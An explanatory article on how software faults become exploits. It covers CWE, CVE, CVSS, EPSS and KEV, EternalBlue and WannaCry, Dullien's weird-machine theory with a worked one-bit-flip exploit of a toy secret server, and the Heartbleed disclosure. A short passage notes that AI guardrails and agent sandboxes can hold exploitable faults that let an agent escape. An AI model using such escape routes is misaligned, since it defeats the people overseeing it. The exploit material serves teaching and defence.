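# How a fault in a system becomes an exploit, and why guardrails and sandboxes share the problem

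## The terms security practice uses, from fault to exploit

In computer security, an exploit is a repeatable way of using a fault in a system to make that system break its own security rules. For example, the rules might forbid a stranger on the internet from running programs on a hospital's computers, or a web page from reading the files on a visitor's disk. Nearly every large system contains faults, and most of them never help an attacker. Engineers defend against the rest with sandboxes that confine untrusted programs, scanners and firewalls that look for attacks and, more recently, guardrails around AI systems. But people build these defences too, and the defences have to handle input that an attacker may have written, so they can contain exploitable faults of their own.

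### From a mistake to an attack

A *fault* is a mistake in a system's design, code or configuration. For example, a programmer might forget to check the length of an incoming message, or an administrator might leave a default password in place. An attacker can't necessarily use a fault. If a program is run only by its author, on the author's own data, a fault in it may be only a nuisance.

A *weakness* is a general type of mistake, such as the missing length check, that turns up in many unrelated programs. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, catalogues these types in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). The *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that "under certain circumstances, could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". Entries range from the very abstract, such as CWE-682 ("Incorrect Calculation"), to the fairly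 specific, such as CWE-22, which covers programs that let a user reach files outside the one folder they should have access to.

A *vulnerability* is a fault in a particular system that an attacker could reach with input and use to break a security rule. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has long handled vulnerability reports between researchers and software makers, defines it as a set of conditions that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. Most products have no written policy, and MITRE observes that the policy generally lies in the code or in the programmer's assumptions. Two competent people can therefore disagree about whether the same behaviour is a vulnerability. CERT/CC also lists configuration choices, unexpected interactions between systems and changes in the environment as causes, so a vulnerability can exist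 without a wrong line of code.

The *attack surface* is every part of a system that an attacker's input can reach; a server that accepts connections from the whole internet has a larger one than the same server behind a firewall. A *trust boundary* is where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted part. MITRE's nearest term is "control sphere", the set of resources and behaviours available to one actor or to a group under the same restrictions. Vulnerabilities arise when a product fails to enforce the boundary of a sphere, or when its developers make the sphere larger than they intended.

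MITRE's glossary describes the steps of one attack across such a boundary, SQL injection, in which text that an attacker types into a form becomes part of a database command. The program reads the text at the interaction point. It then checks the text for dangerous characters, but incorrectly, and from this crossover point onward it wrongly assumes that the text is safe. At the trigger point the program sends the finished command to the database server and can no longer prevent the violation. At the activation point the server processes the command and runs the attacker's *payload*, the part of the attack that does what the attacker wanted. The mistake is in the program, but the damage occurs two steps later in the database server, which is one reason such faults are hard to spot by reading code.

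Even a vulnerability is only an opportunity. A *proof of concept* demonstrates that someone can trigger or use it, perhaps on one version of the product, on the researcher's own machine, one time in five. An *exploit* adds the repeatable method: an input, a piece of code or a procedure that breaks the rule again and again. (Formal theory has a stricter definition, in terms of the states that a program can enter.)

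One vulnerability is often not enough, because it may give the attacker only a single power, such as reading memory that should stay hidden. Practitioners call such a power a *primitive*. An attacker who needs more will use several vulnerabilities in sequence, which is called an *exploit chain*. CWE uses "chain" differently, for a sequence of weaknesses in which one creates the conditions for the next. For example, a program may calculate how much memory it needs, get a number too large for the space reserved for the result, and so set aside too little memory and write past the end of it. That sequence is common enough to have its own entry, CWE-680, and an attacker may encounter the whole sequence as a single vulnerability.

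### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue, WannaCry and the Windows flaw they exploited were three separate things, but news reports in 2017 used the two names almost interchangeably, sometimes for the flaw and sometimes for an attack on it.

The flaw, CVE-2017-0144, was in the Windows component that handles version 1 of Server Message Block, a protocol for sharing files and printers over a network. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2017-0144* (2017), it affected Windows versions from Vista to 10 and several editions of Windows Server, and it let remote attackers run code of their choice on a machine by sending it specially made packets. The file-sharing service was the attack surface, and the packets crossed a trust boundary from the network into the operating system.

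EternalBlue is the exploit, the working method for turning that flaw into control of a machine. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in a set of tools reportedly stolen from the US National Security Agency. WannaCry is malware that spread around the world in May 2017. It used EternalBlue to move from one computer to the next without any action by a user, and it carried a payload that encrypted victims' files and demanded money for them. Another piece of malware, NotPetya, used the same exploit a few weeks later. As CERT/CC points out, malware doesn't have to use an exploit. For example, a malicious attachment may not need one if somebody opens it.

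Anyone choosing a remedy has to distinguish between the flaw, the exploit and the malware. An antivirus signature for WannaCry stops WannaCry but leaves the flaw open to the next program that carries EternalBlue. Microsoft's patch, released in March 2017, two months before WannaCry, closed the flaw itself, so EternalBlue no longer worked on patched machines, whatever malware carried it. The machines that WannaCry infected through the flaw had not been patched.

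### Patches and disclosure

A *patch* is a change to a product that removes a vulnerability. A *mitigation* leaves the fault in place but makes it harder to exploit, for instance by switching off the feature that contains it. CERT/CC distinguishes a vulnerable product from a vulnerable instance of that product. In the WannaCry case, the supported versions of Windows had a fix by May 2017, but many computers running them had not installed it. Some flaws also need an unusual configuration, so a particular installation may be safe even though the product is vulnerable.

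In *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, the finder reports a vulnerability to the vendor, sometimes through a coordinator such as CERT/CC, and the parties share information while the vendor prepares a fix. This usually results in a patch and a public record. The older name, "responsible disclosure", has become less common because vendors called finders irresponsible for publishing before a patch was ready, while finders said the same of vendors who took too long. The timing matters because publication lets users protect themselves but also shows attackers where to look. Attackers can also study a patch to find the flaw it removes.

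### Where usage differs

A *zero-day*, in its most useful sense, is a vulnerability for which the maker has no fix yet, often because the maker does not know about it. An *n-day* is a vulnerability already disclosed, usually with a fix that some users have not installed. By these definitions, CVE-2017-0144 was an n-day when WannaCry struck. If the reports about the National Security Agency are right, it had been a zero-day while the agency kept it secret.

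Not everyone uses "zero-day" this way. Computerwoche's *Analysts*, a trade-press article from when Internet Explorer was the usual target, described zero-day exploits as attacks on flaws that were publicly known but unpatched. In a 2007 exchange on the Bugtraq mailing list, one practitioner wanted to banish the term, calling it a boast borrowed from the software-piracy scene and arguing that every exploit by an outsider is "zero-day" to somebody. Perrin (2007), in *Re*, was willing to drop it if the list could agree on another term for an unpatched vulnerability with a working exploit.

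CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, a page that the centre marks as non-normative, tries to settle the matter by ordering events: when the vendor learns of the flaw, when a fix exists, when the public learns of it, when an exploit appears and when attacks begin. This yields three definitions of a zero-day vulnerability:

- neither the vendor nor the public knows of it (the sense that the US government uses when it decides whether to keep a flaw secret);
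- the public learns of it before the vendor does;
- the public learns of it before a fix is available, whether or not the vendor already knew.

A flaw in a government's secret stockpile meets only the definition that requires secrecy, while a flaw that a researcher publishes when the vendor is still working on the patch meets only the one that requires that no fix exists. "Zero-day exploit" and "zero-day attack" also have three definitions each, depending on whether the exploit or attack comes before the vendor knows, before a fix exists or before the public knows. CERT/CC worries that two people can agree that something is a zero-day without noticing that they mean different things by the word. Any yearly count of zero-days has the same ambiguity.

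"Vulnerability" has no single definition either. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists eighteen definitions from different government publications, some of them nearly identical. Most describe a weakness that a threat could exploit or trigger, and "trigger" covers accidents as well as attacks. At least one requires the weakness to be *known*, which oddly excludes flaws nobody has found yet. Another requires only a software error that causes unintended behaviour, whether or not it breaks a security rule, so a bug that misprints invoices would qualify. The widest, "the inability to withstand adversity", could apply to a bridge as well as to software. The definitions that fit an account of exploits are those closest to CERT/CC's, which require the violation of a security policy, because an exploit has to break some rule.

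Whether a proof of concept counts as an exploit depends on who is defining the term and for what purpose. CERT/CC defines an exploit as software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect. That effect may be no more than showing that the vulnerability exists, so a proof of concept qualifies. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines its terms in order to record attacks. Its *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* describes a proof of concept as code that would allow exploitation if someone ran it, but does not count publishing or researching that code as "active exploitation". The two positions are compatible because CERT/CC is defining a kind of software, while CISA is defining an event. A stricter usage reserves "exploit" for a method that works repeatably. This distinction is useful because making a method repeatable can take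 an attacker a great deal of work.

### What the catalogues and scores record

CWE classifies types of mistake. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE) gives each publicly known vulnerability an identifier, so that vendors, scanning tools and news reports can all refer to the same one. Software makers, open-source projects, research groups and others can volunteer as numbering authorities, which assign the identifiers. A published record needs only the identifier, a prose description and one public reference. It need not include evidence that an exploit exists. Many vulnerabilities never receive an identifier, because an operator who finds a misconfigured router or a vulnerability in a website can often repair it immediately, without the public hearing of it.

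The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) measures the severity of a flaw on a scale from 0 to 10. Its base score reflects how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, and how much it harms the system's secrecy, integrity and availability. FIRST, the international association of incident-response teams, owns CVSS. Its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) has the words "Measures Severity, not Risk" in a section heading and warns against using the base score alone.

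The scoring system also has threat metrics, which can change over time as people publish proofs of concept or report attacks, and environmental metrics, which adjust the score to one organisation's circumstances. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which many organisations consult for scores, leaves both to its users. As a result, the score that circulates is usually the base score, which FIRST says not to use alone.

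A flaw's base score describes what happens if an attacker tries to exploit it and succeeds, so it measures severity, not the likelihood that anyone will try. A flaw in a program with two hundred users can score near the maximum and never attract an attacker, while a flaw with a middling score in a product that every company runs may attract dozens.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a statistical model that estimates the probability that someone will exploit a published CVE within 30 days, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. It draws on about 1,400 signals, including exploit databases and threat-intelligence feeds. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, the announcement of the June 2026 version by Empirical Security, which builds the model, argues that an organisation that fixes everything with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more takes on over half of all published vulnerabilities, though attackers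 will use only a small fraction of those. The company has a product to promote, but its argument agrees with FIRST's own warning. The new version is far better than chance but still some way from reliable. The company reports that it scores 0.633, against 0.514 for the old version, on a measure where random guessing scores about 0.025 and perfect ranking scores 1.0.

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited or tried to exploit. Each entry needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of the exploitation or attempt, and a clear remedy. Attacks on honeypots, which are decoy systems that defenders set up to be attacked, count as evidence, but scanning and research do not. Absence from the catalogue is weak evidence of safety, because a flaw without a CVE number cannot be listed, however many attackers use it.

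The flaw behind EternalBlue has an entry in almost all of these systems. The values below come from OpenCVE and from *CVE-2017-0144* (2017), the record kept by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

| System | What it records | Entry for the EternalBlue flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CWE | Type of mistake | No specific type given |
| CVE | Name of one public vulnerability | CVE-2017-0144 |
| CVSS | Severity | 8.8 (version 3.x); 9.3 (version 2.0) |
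| EPSS | Estimated probability of exploitation within 30 days | 99.2% |
| KEV | Evidence of actual or attempted attacks | Listed |

The severity score for the same Windows flaw moved by half a point because FIRST changed the formula. Version 3 rates 8.8 as "High" and starts "Critical" at 9.0, so an organisation that patched only critical flaws would have left this one unpatched. The EPSS figure of 99.2 percent adds little for a flaw with a famous exploit that has been public since 2017. EPSS is more useful for the thousands of new entries that nobody has heard anything about.

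US policy has moved the same way. In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to prioritize patches by whether the affected machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack gives. The four criteria do not include a CVSS score. Exposure is the only one a central database cannot supply, because it depends on where an agency has put its machines.

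### Sandboxes and guardrails

A *sandbox* is an environment that runs untrusted code, or an AI agent, while limiting the files, network connections and operating system functions it can reach. These limits depend on a *trusted computing base*, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the limits to hold. A fault in that base can let the code or agent escape the sandbox.

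A *guardrail* is a training method, filter, monitor or permission check that developers use to keep an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions within set limits. Some guardrails are ordinary code and have ordinary faults. Others depend on what a model has learned, so a mistake may not be in any line of code that a programmer could find and correct.

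## What an exploit is in formal theory

An exploit makes a system break its own security rules. People who write exploits have long shared an understanding of what happens inside the computer when it does, but they have rarely published it. They call the central idea the *weird machine*, an unintended computer that appears inside a faulty program and that an attacker can program by sending input. *What are Weird Machines?*, a Dartmouth College reading list, dates the term to a 2009 talk.

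The security researcher Thomas Dullien turned this folklore into definitions and proofs in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017). He had explained why he thought the field needed them in *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks* (2016). Experts would dismiss a flaw as a single-bit error that nobody could exploit, and without a definition of "exploit" there was no way to show whether they were right.

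### The intended machine and the program that imitates it

A finite-state machine is a set of states with rules for moving between them. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push locks it again. Any program on a real computer fits this description because the computer's memory is finite, although the number of states may be enormous.

Dullien starts from the machine the programmer wanted, which he calls the *intended finite-state machine* and which has no bugs by definition. The programmer has only a general-purpose computer, and so writes a program that makes it imitate the intended machine. In this view, all software is an emulator of some intended machine. Defining a flaw requires this concept, because the definition has to say what the flawless version would have done.

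The state of the computer consists of the contents of its memory and the line of the program that it will run next. Each possible state belongs to exactly one of three groups:

- A *sane* state represents a state of the intended machine. Several sane states can represent the same intended one, for instance if they hold the same items in a different order.
- A *transitory* state occurs partway through an intended step, such as when the program has written a password to memory but not yet the secret that goes with it. It must lead to the intended sane state whatever input arrives, and before the program produces any output.
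- A *weird* state is any other state. It has no meaning in terms of the intended machine.

Programming mistakes are probably the most common cause of weird states. A hardware fault that flips a bit in memory can also cause one, as can a disk error that damages the stored copy of the program.

The program usually cannot detect that the computer has entered a weird state, so it keeps running and applies steps designed for sane states. The result is usually another weird state. Each new input triggers another such step, so an attacker who chooses the inputs also chooses the sequence of steps, which amounts to programming. The programmer thinks of the code and memory as the program and the input as data, whereas the attacker treats the input as the program and the contents of memory as data. The two views are mathematically equivalent, and the attacker's view is harmless as long as the computer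 stays in sane states.

The weird machine is the computing device that results when the program's ordinary steps operate on weird states. Nobody designed its instructions, so they are awkward to use, and the attacker has to work out what each one does.

Dullien defines exploitation as having three parts. In *setup*, the attacker brings the program into a suitable sane state. In *instantiation*, the attacker moves it into a weird state. In *programming*, the attacker sends inputs that drive the weird machine until it violates a security property of the intended machine. The exploit is the program for the weird machine, and a single vulnerability probably allows infinitely many exploits.

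A security property is a statement about the intended machine's states, inputs and outputs that its designer requires to be true. An exploit must violate such a property, which distinguishes it from an ordinary malfunction. A program that enters a weird state and prints nonsense has malfunctioned, but nobody has exploited it unless the output violates a security property.

### A server that keeps secrets

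Dullien's worked example is a server that stores up to 5,000 pairs, each a password and a secret. Both are 32-bit numbers, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible passwords. Every message to the server is also a pair of numbers. If the password in the message is new, the server stores the pair. If the password is already in memory, the server prints the matching secret and deletes the pair. The server prints 0 if either number is zero or if its memory is full.

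The security rule is that nobody should get a secret except by knowing or guessing its password. To make this exact, Dullien borrows a device from cryptography and turns the rule into a game. The attacker sends some messages. The defender then picks a password and a secret at random and deposits them. The attacker sends more messages, and wins if the defender's secret appears in the server's output. If the attacker sends *n* messages in all, the rule requires that

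probability of winning ≤ *n* / 2³².

With 1,000 messages, for example, the attacker's chance must be no better than about 1 in 4.3 million.

Dullien then also lets the attacker pause the server once, at any moment after the defender's deposit, flip one bit anywhere in memory except in the seven cells that serve as processor registers, and let the server continue. This is deliberately generous, because a program that withstands such an attacker will also withstand weaker ones.

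### How one flipped bit breaks the linked list

Dullien wrote two versions of the server, which imitate the same intended machine but organise memory differently. One uses linked lists, a standard way to avoid searching through all of memory. Each entry takes up three neighbouring cells, which hold a password, a secret and a link (the address of the next entry). The server keeps one list of entries in use and another of free entries. When it deletes a password-secret pair, it writes the address of the first free entry into the deleted entry's link cell and puts the deleted entry at the front of the free list.

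The attacker first deposits three pairs, which fill cells 0 to 8. The defender's pair goes into cells 9 to 11. The attacker then withdraws two pairs and deposits two new ones. Cells 6 to 8, right beside the defender's entry, now hold a pair that the attacker knows, and another of the attacker's entries has a link to cell 6. The free list now starts at cell 12. After this setup, the server is still in a sane state.

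Next the attacker flips the last bit of the link to cell 6, so that it points to cell 7. The server is now in a weird state, because it will read an entry that starts one cell too late.

| Cell | What the server stored there | How the server now reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Attacker's password | Skipped |
| 7 | Attacker's secret | Password |
| 8 | Link | Secret |
| 9 | Defender's password | Link |
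| 10 | Defender's secret | Outside this entry |

The attacker sends a message whose password is the number in cell 7, which the attacker chose. The server finds the match, prints the contents of cell 8 and deletes the supposed entry. As part of the deletion, it writes the address of the first free entry, 12, into cell 9, which it treats as the link cell but which holds the defender's password. This changes the defender's password to 12, so the attacker sends 12 as a password, and the server prints the defender's secret.

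After the flip, the exploit takes two messages and no guessing. The server ran only its own instructions, in an order the programmer had allowed for. Many defences work by preventing attackers from diverting a program to instructions of their choice, so they would not have stopped this exploit. Dullien suspects that attackers like to take over the processor mainly because it is well documented, and therefore much easier to program than a weird machine.

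### Why the flat array holds

The other version of the server keeps its pairs in a flat array, one long row that it searches from the beginning each time. It stores no addresses among the pairs, so a flipped bit can only change a password or a secret and can't redirect the server to the wrong place.

To show that this version is safe, Dullien compares two attackers, one who can flip a bit and one who can't. He argues that the second can imitate the first by sending some extra messages. If so, flipping a bit gives an attacker no more than those messages would. He lists five things that a flip can do.

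| Effect of the flip | State | What the ordinary attacker does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Changes one bit of a password | Sane | Withdraws the pair and deposits it under the changed password |
| Changes one bit of a secret | Sane | Withdraws the pair and deposits it with the changed secret |
| Turns a password into zero, which removes the pair | Sane | Withdraws the pair |
| Gives two pairs the same password | Weird | Keeps the second pair under a password that nobody else uses |
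| Turns a secret into zero | Weird | Sends a message of two zeros, to which the server also replies 0 |

An ordinary attacker needs a pair's password to withdraw it. Flipping a bit of an unknown password only replaces it with another unknown password, so the flip doesn't help the attacker. The two weird states don't help either. When two pairs have the same password, for example, messages with other passwords leave the duplication in place, and a message with the shared password removes one of the pairs and returns the server to a sane state.

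The ordinary attacker needs the extra messages because the server always puts a new pair in the first empty place. To get a pair into a particular place, the attacker may have to fill up to 4,999 others with dummy pairs and remove them afterwards. That takes 9,998 messages, which Dullien rounds up to 10,000. An attacker who flips a bit and sends *n* messages therefore wins with probability at most (*n* + 10,000) / 2³². The flip adds at most about 1 in 430,000 to the chance of winning.

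Dullien makes a stronger claim, that the flip can't even double the odds. The imitation doesn't quite prove this for attacks of fewer than 10,000 messages, though the weaker bound still shows that the flip is nearly worthless. He also states the list of five effects without proof, leaving the reader to check it against the 45-line program. The list omits flips in empty places, which he had covered in the 2016 talk. At worst, the server prints a zero or overwrites the altered place, and then returns to a sane state. These gaps in the argument are small and look repairable.

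### Complexity and the difficulty of ruling exploits out

The two servers do the same job, so the difference in safety comes entirely from how they organise memory. A linked list, one of the first structures programming students learn, was enough to let an attacker turn one wrong bit into a stolen secret. Dullien concludes that complexity helps the attacker, since every operation the program can perform is a potential instruction for the weird machine, and that much less of it is needed than people assume. He is particularly wary of memory cells that refer to other cells. Programmers use such structures because they are fast, whereas the flat array may require a search of all 5,000 places to answer one message.

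Two programs of under 70 lines show that a small difference in design can determine whether a program can be exploited, and that the size of the initial error doesn't reliably predict the damage. They can't show how exploitability grows with program size.

It is also much easier to show that a flaw is exploitable than that it isn't. One working exploit is enough to show that it is. To prove a flaw unexploitable, an analyst has to rule out every possible program for a machine whose instructions nobody has documented, starting from every weird state the flaw allows. Dullien thinks this may be why experts have repeatedly and wrongly declared flaws harmless. But as the flat array shows, such a judgement can sometimes be proved, at least for a simple program and a stated kind of attacker.

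Proving that a program is non-exploitable differs from proving that it is correct. In the 2016 talk, Dullien called a program provably correct if no software-only path leads into a weird state, and non-exploitable if every weird state that a given attacker can reach resolves harmlessly into a sane one. A bug-free linked-list server would still leak the defender's secret if a hardware fault flipped the right bit, whereas the flat-array server can enter weird states without leaking it.

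The theory also gives a reason to expect little from defences that block one particular technique. Such a defence blocks one way of programming the weird machine, but the attacker can look for another and reuse it against the same product. Dullien prefers measures that detect corrupted memory and stop the program, because they work whatever the attacker planned to do next.

### Why Turing-completeness is the wrong test

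A system is *Turing-complete* if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. Academic papers on attack techniques often prove that a technique is Turing-complete to show how powerful it is. In the 2016 talk, Dullien called this a misuse of the term.

One of his reasons is that general computing power needn't break any rule. A spreadsheet with a macro language can compute more or less anything, and its users want it to. Dullien points out that one can trivially design an intended machine that simulates a Turing-complete one without violating any security property. An attack can also succeed without general computation, as when the attacker on the linked-list server got the secret with two messages. In Dullien's view, an attack has to demonstrate the violation of a security property. He allows that Turing-complete computation *on arbitrary memory*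 matters a great deal, since an attacker who has it can reach any state and so break every rule.

In *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019), Paykin, Mertens and colleagues agree that Turing-completeness isn't the attacker's goal. They add that, in practice, it matters how easily an attacker can program the weird machine. A vulnerability is especially dangerous if attackers can build complicated attacks from simple, well-understood pieces.

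### Exploits as proofs

Dullien's definitions build on an earlier, less formal account in *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011), which traced how exploit writers gradually stopped bringing their own code. In the 1990s, a typical attack placed the attacker's instructions in a buffer, a region of memory reserved for input. The input was too long for the buffer, and the excess overwrote the address at which the program would continue, so the program jumped to those instructions. Attackers then learned to use code already in the target, first a single function, then several in a row, and eventually arbitrary fragments joined by carefully arranged data.

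Bratus and colleagues call each borrowed fragment a "weird instruction". For instance, many programs use a memory allocator that records free blocks in a linked list. If an attacker can overwrite the links, the allocator's routine bookkeeping will write a value to an address, both chosen by the attacker. Security practitioners call this a primitive, and writing an exploit consists of finding such primitives and combining them into a program.

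Bratus and colleagues also compare exploits to mathematical proofs. A working exploit makes the target perform a computation that its builders thought impossible, which proves that the target can do it. Other practitioners check the exploit and study it for new tricks, as mathematicians do with a proof. *How Exploits Impact Computer Science Theory*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, likewise calls an exploit "a constructive proof of vulnerability". The comparison fits well with Dullien's definition and explains why a failed attempt at exploitation shows so little, since failing to find a proof doesn't refute the theorem.

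The commentary goes further than Dullien in treating exploitability as endemic to modern computing systems. It describes the programmer's original error as only one of many ways into the same weird machine, so blocking one leaves others for attackers to find. This is too strong as a general law, though it may be a fair description of browsers, operating systems and processors. The flat-array server also has a weird machine, but an attacker who can flip one bit gets practically nothing from it.

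### Exploits as failures of translation

Paykin and colleagues, at the software research company Galois, object that programmers rarely think in state machines and that Dullien's approach doesn't explain how the intended machine relates to the program that implements it. They replace the intended machine, which exists only in the programmer's head, with the program as its author wrote it in a high-level language. A *compiler* translates this program into a lower-level form that a computer can run. The original language has rules, for example that outside code can't read a variable marked private, but the translated program runs in an environment where those rules may no longer apply.

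They define an exploit as an attack on the translated program that produces behaviour no surrounding code in the original language could produce. More formally, attacking code or input A at the lower level is an exploit of a vulnerable component V if no surrounding code C in the original language, combined with V, behaves like A combined with the translated V. The weird machine of V is the set of all behaviours that such attacks can produce. A compiler therefore has no exploits exactly when it preserves every security property of the original programs.

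SQL injection is one example. In the original language, a query takes a user number and returns that user's record. The translated query is text that includes whatever the visitor typed, so an attacker can type input that makes it return the whole table, which no user number could have done in the original.

This approach catches some attacks that Dullien's definition excludes. Suppose a fault takes a program directly from "logged out" to "logged in" without a password. Both states are sane, so under Dullien's definition there is no weird state and no exploitation, even though the program has done something its designer ruled out. Paykin and colleagues count this as an exploit because they look only at behaviour. Three of the five cases in Dullien's proof deal with unintended moves between sane states, although his definition doesn't cover them. Conversely, Paykin and colleagues don't count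 it as an exploit when a program breaks the rules of its language but behaves exactly as some rule-abiding program would.

Their approach can also cover attacks that rely on timing. For example, a program might compare a password with the correct one letter by letter and stop at the first mistake. In the original language, an attacker learns only whether the guess was right. On a real computer, a guess with more correct letters at the start takes slightly longer to reject, so the attacker can find the password one letter at a time. If the attacker knows the password is eight lower-case letters, this takes at most 208 guesses, compared with about 209 billion possible passwords.

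The definition gives odd results elsewhere. Paykin and colleagues describe a case where the original language assumes unlimited memory but the real computer runs out, so merely causing the error counts as an exploit. They also describe an attack that makes a program print a password written into its own source code. This doesn't count, because other code in the original language could have printed the same word by itself. They offer a stricter definition that covers the password attack but also includes harmless programs, and they report settling on their main definition only "after some debate".

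### Where the theory stops

Dullien's proof covers only a small program on an imaginary computer, attacked by somebody who can flip one bit once and can't alter the program. It assumes, without proving it, that the server keeps its rule when nobody tampers with memory.

The proof is also valid only for the game, in which the defender deposits one secret and never withdraws it. In real use, people would withdraw their secrets. When the flat-array server deletes a pair, it clears the password but leaves the old secret in the next cell. An attacker with the same single flip could then set one bit in the cleared password cell, giving the leftover secret a password that the attacker knows.

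The theory is also harder to apply in general because hardly any real program has a full specification. The secret server's specification fits in a few lines of mathematics, but the intended machine for a web browser or an operating system exists only in scattered documents and in the heads of programmers who may disagree. There may therefore be no fact about whether an unusual state is weird or merely unforeseen. Dullien acknowledges that programmers often work from an incomplete specification or none at all. In such cases the theory still explains what an exploit is, but it can't be used to prove that none exists. AI models are even further from meeting the theory's conditions, because nobody has specified their intended behaviour state by state. Paykin and colleagues avoid the need for a separate specification by starting from the source code, but this assumes that the code expresses what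 its author wanted.

That assumption fails when the design is bad. In Dullien's scheme, every security property has to be true of the intended machine, so a program that correctly implements a bad design never enters a weird state. The secret server is a mild example. It allows unlimited guesses, so an attacker who can send 4.3 billion messages is sure to find the password. Most reviewers would call that a vulnerability, and it would meet CERT/CC's definition if the owner's policy was to keep strangers out, but the server meets its specification. Paykin and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap. Under their definition, a program that always stores passwords in readable form has no exploits, even though it is insecure by any ordinary standard.

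Specifications also tend to describe one component at a time, but an attacker deals with the whole system. Bratus and colleagues illustrated this in 2011 with a secure server that depends on faulty libraries to process its input. *Weird Machine Compositors* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) makes the stronger claim that components that are each correct on their own can still form an exploitable system when one passes its output to the next.

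## How two known faults became attacks

People who write exploits usually start with a crash or a suspicious line of code, rather than the complete description of a program that formal theory starts with. They then have to answer a series of questions, and an unfavorable answer to any of them can end the work.

| Question | The fault goes no further if, for example, |
|---|---|
| Is there a fault? | the designers intended the odd behaviour |
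| Can someone trigger it at will? | it needs a coincidence that happens about once a month |
| Can an attacker's input reach it? | the faulty code reads only files that the program wrote itself |
| What primitive does it give? | the program stops at once, before doing anything useful to an attacker |
| What stands in the way? | the faulty code runs in a sandbox that contains nothing of value |
| Is the result reliable? | nine attempts in ten crash the program and alert its owner |
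| What does it achieve? | the attacker can read only data that is already public |

An attack has to get through all seven stages, which is why most faults never lead to one. If, for illustration, half of the remaining faults got past each of the six stages after the first, one in 64 would reach the end. Published vulnerabilities have usually passed several stages already, but attackers still use only a small fraction of them, as Empirical Security argued when promoting its scoring model.

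A fault that can't be exploited on its own may become exploitable when another flaw supplies what it lacks. The obstacles to exploitation also change over time. *The Good, the Bad, and the Weird*, an essay from the security company Trail of Bits, traces the contest between mitigations and attackers back to the Morris worm of 1988.

### Heartbleed and the missing length check

Heartbleed (CVE-2014-0160) passed through these stages unusually easily. It was a mistake in OpenSSL, a free library that much of the web used to encrypt its connections with a protocol called TLS. An optional extension to TLS lets either computer check that the other is still there by sending a short "heartbeat" message. The other computer then sends the same data back.

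A heartbeat message contains some data and a number stating how long the data are. *Answering the Critical Question* (2014), by the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, explains that the code building the reply copied as many bytes as the number stated, without checking how much data had arrived. If the number was too large, the code also copied whatever came next in memory. The number takes up two bytes, so one reply could contain up to about 64 kilobytes. OpenSSL's advisory (2014) describes the mistake as a missing bounds check. The corrected code compares the two lengths and discards the message if the stated one is too large.

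Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues reconstructed the timeline in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014). The faulty code entered OpenSSL on 31 December 2011 and reached users on 14 March 2012. Normal use would not have revealed the mistake, because ordinary software states the correct length. Neel Mehta of Google found it on 21 March 2014. Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it independently on 2 April, and OpenSSL released a fix on 7 April. Two discoveries within two weeks make it plausible, but don't show, that somebody else had found the flaw earlier and kept quiet. Durumeric and colleagues think a code review would probably have caught the mistake, but one of OpenSSL's core developers had reviewed the change before accepting it and missed it.

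The flaw only let an attacker read a stretch of memory next to the message. The attacker couldn't choose what that memory contained, but could repeat the request as often as necessary. The request worked during connection setup, before the server had checked who was connecting, and it left nothing unusual in the server's logs.

Codenomicon attacked its own services to see what would leak. Its public information page, *The Heartbleed Bug* (2014), lists secret keys, user names, passwords, instant messages, emails and business documents. Leaked memory could also include memory addresses and the secret values that some mitigations depend on, which might help an attacker exploit another flaw in the same program.

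Durumeric and colleagues estimated that 24 to 55 percent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at first, as were at least 44 of the top 100 sites. The range is wide because few people had paid attention to the heartbeat extension before the announcement. Most of these sites didn't need the extension, since its designers had mainly intended it for a variant of TLS that can't rely on the underlying connection to report whether the other side is still present. Older versions of OpenSSL didn't have it, so the sites at risk were those that had upgraded, many of them to get newer and stronger versions of TLS.

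### The argument over private keys

Within days, it was clear that Heartbleed exposed passwords, but experts disagreed about whether it also exposed a site's private key, the secret number the site uses to prove its identity. Anyone who copies the key can impersonate the site. They can also decrypt traffic they recorded earlier, unless the site used forward secrecy, which protects each session with a temporary key. If keys could leak, every affected site had to replace its key and revoke the old certificate (the public document that ties a key to a site's name), as well as install the patch.

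On 9 April, Errata Security's *Why heartbleed doesn't leak the private key* (2014) wrongly argued that most software was safe. The server filled its whole reply by copying past the end of the incoming message. The post had misread the code and claimed that the server set aside a large block of memory for the reply, filled only a little of it, and sent the rest with whatever earlier data it contained. In that case, only memory that the program had already released could leak, and programs don't normally release the memory that contains their private key. A reader pointed out the error in the comments, and the author withdrew the post, writing "I got this completely wrong!"

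Cloudflare read the code correctly but reached a similar conclusion. Its server program loaded the key at a low memory address at startup. It stored incoming messages later, at higher addresses, and the flaw only let an attacker read upwards from a message. Cloudflare's engineers printed the address of each message and never found one below the key. They also attacked their own test server and searched gigabytes of leaked memory without finding the key. On 11 April they wrote that stealing a key from most servers of this type was "at least extremely hard and, likely, impossible".

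Cloudflare had a reason to hope that private keys could not be stolen. Durumeric and colleagues report that the company estimated mass certificate revocation would cost about $400,000 a month in extra network traffic. Even so, it had already begun replacing its customers' keys, and it set up a deliberately vulnerable server and invited the public to steal that server's key.

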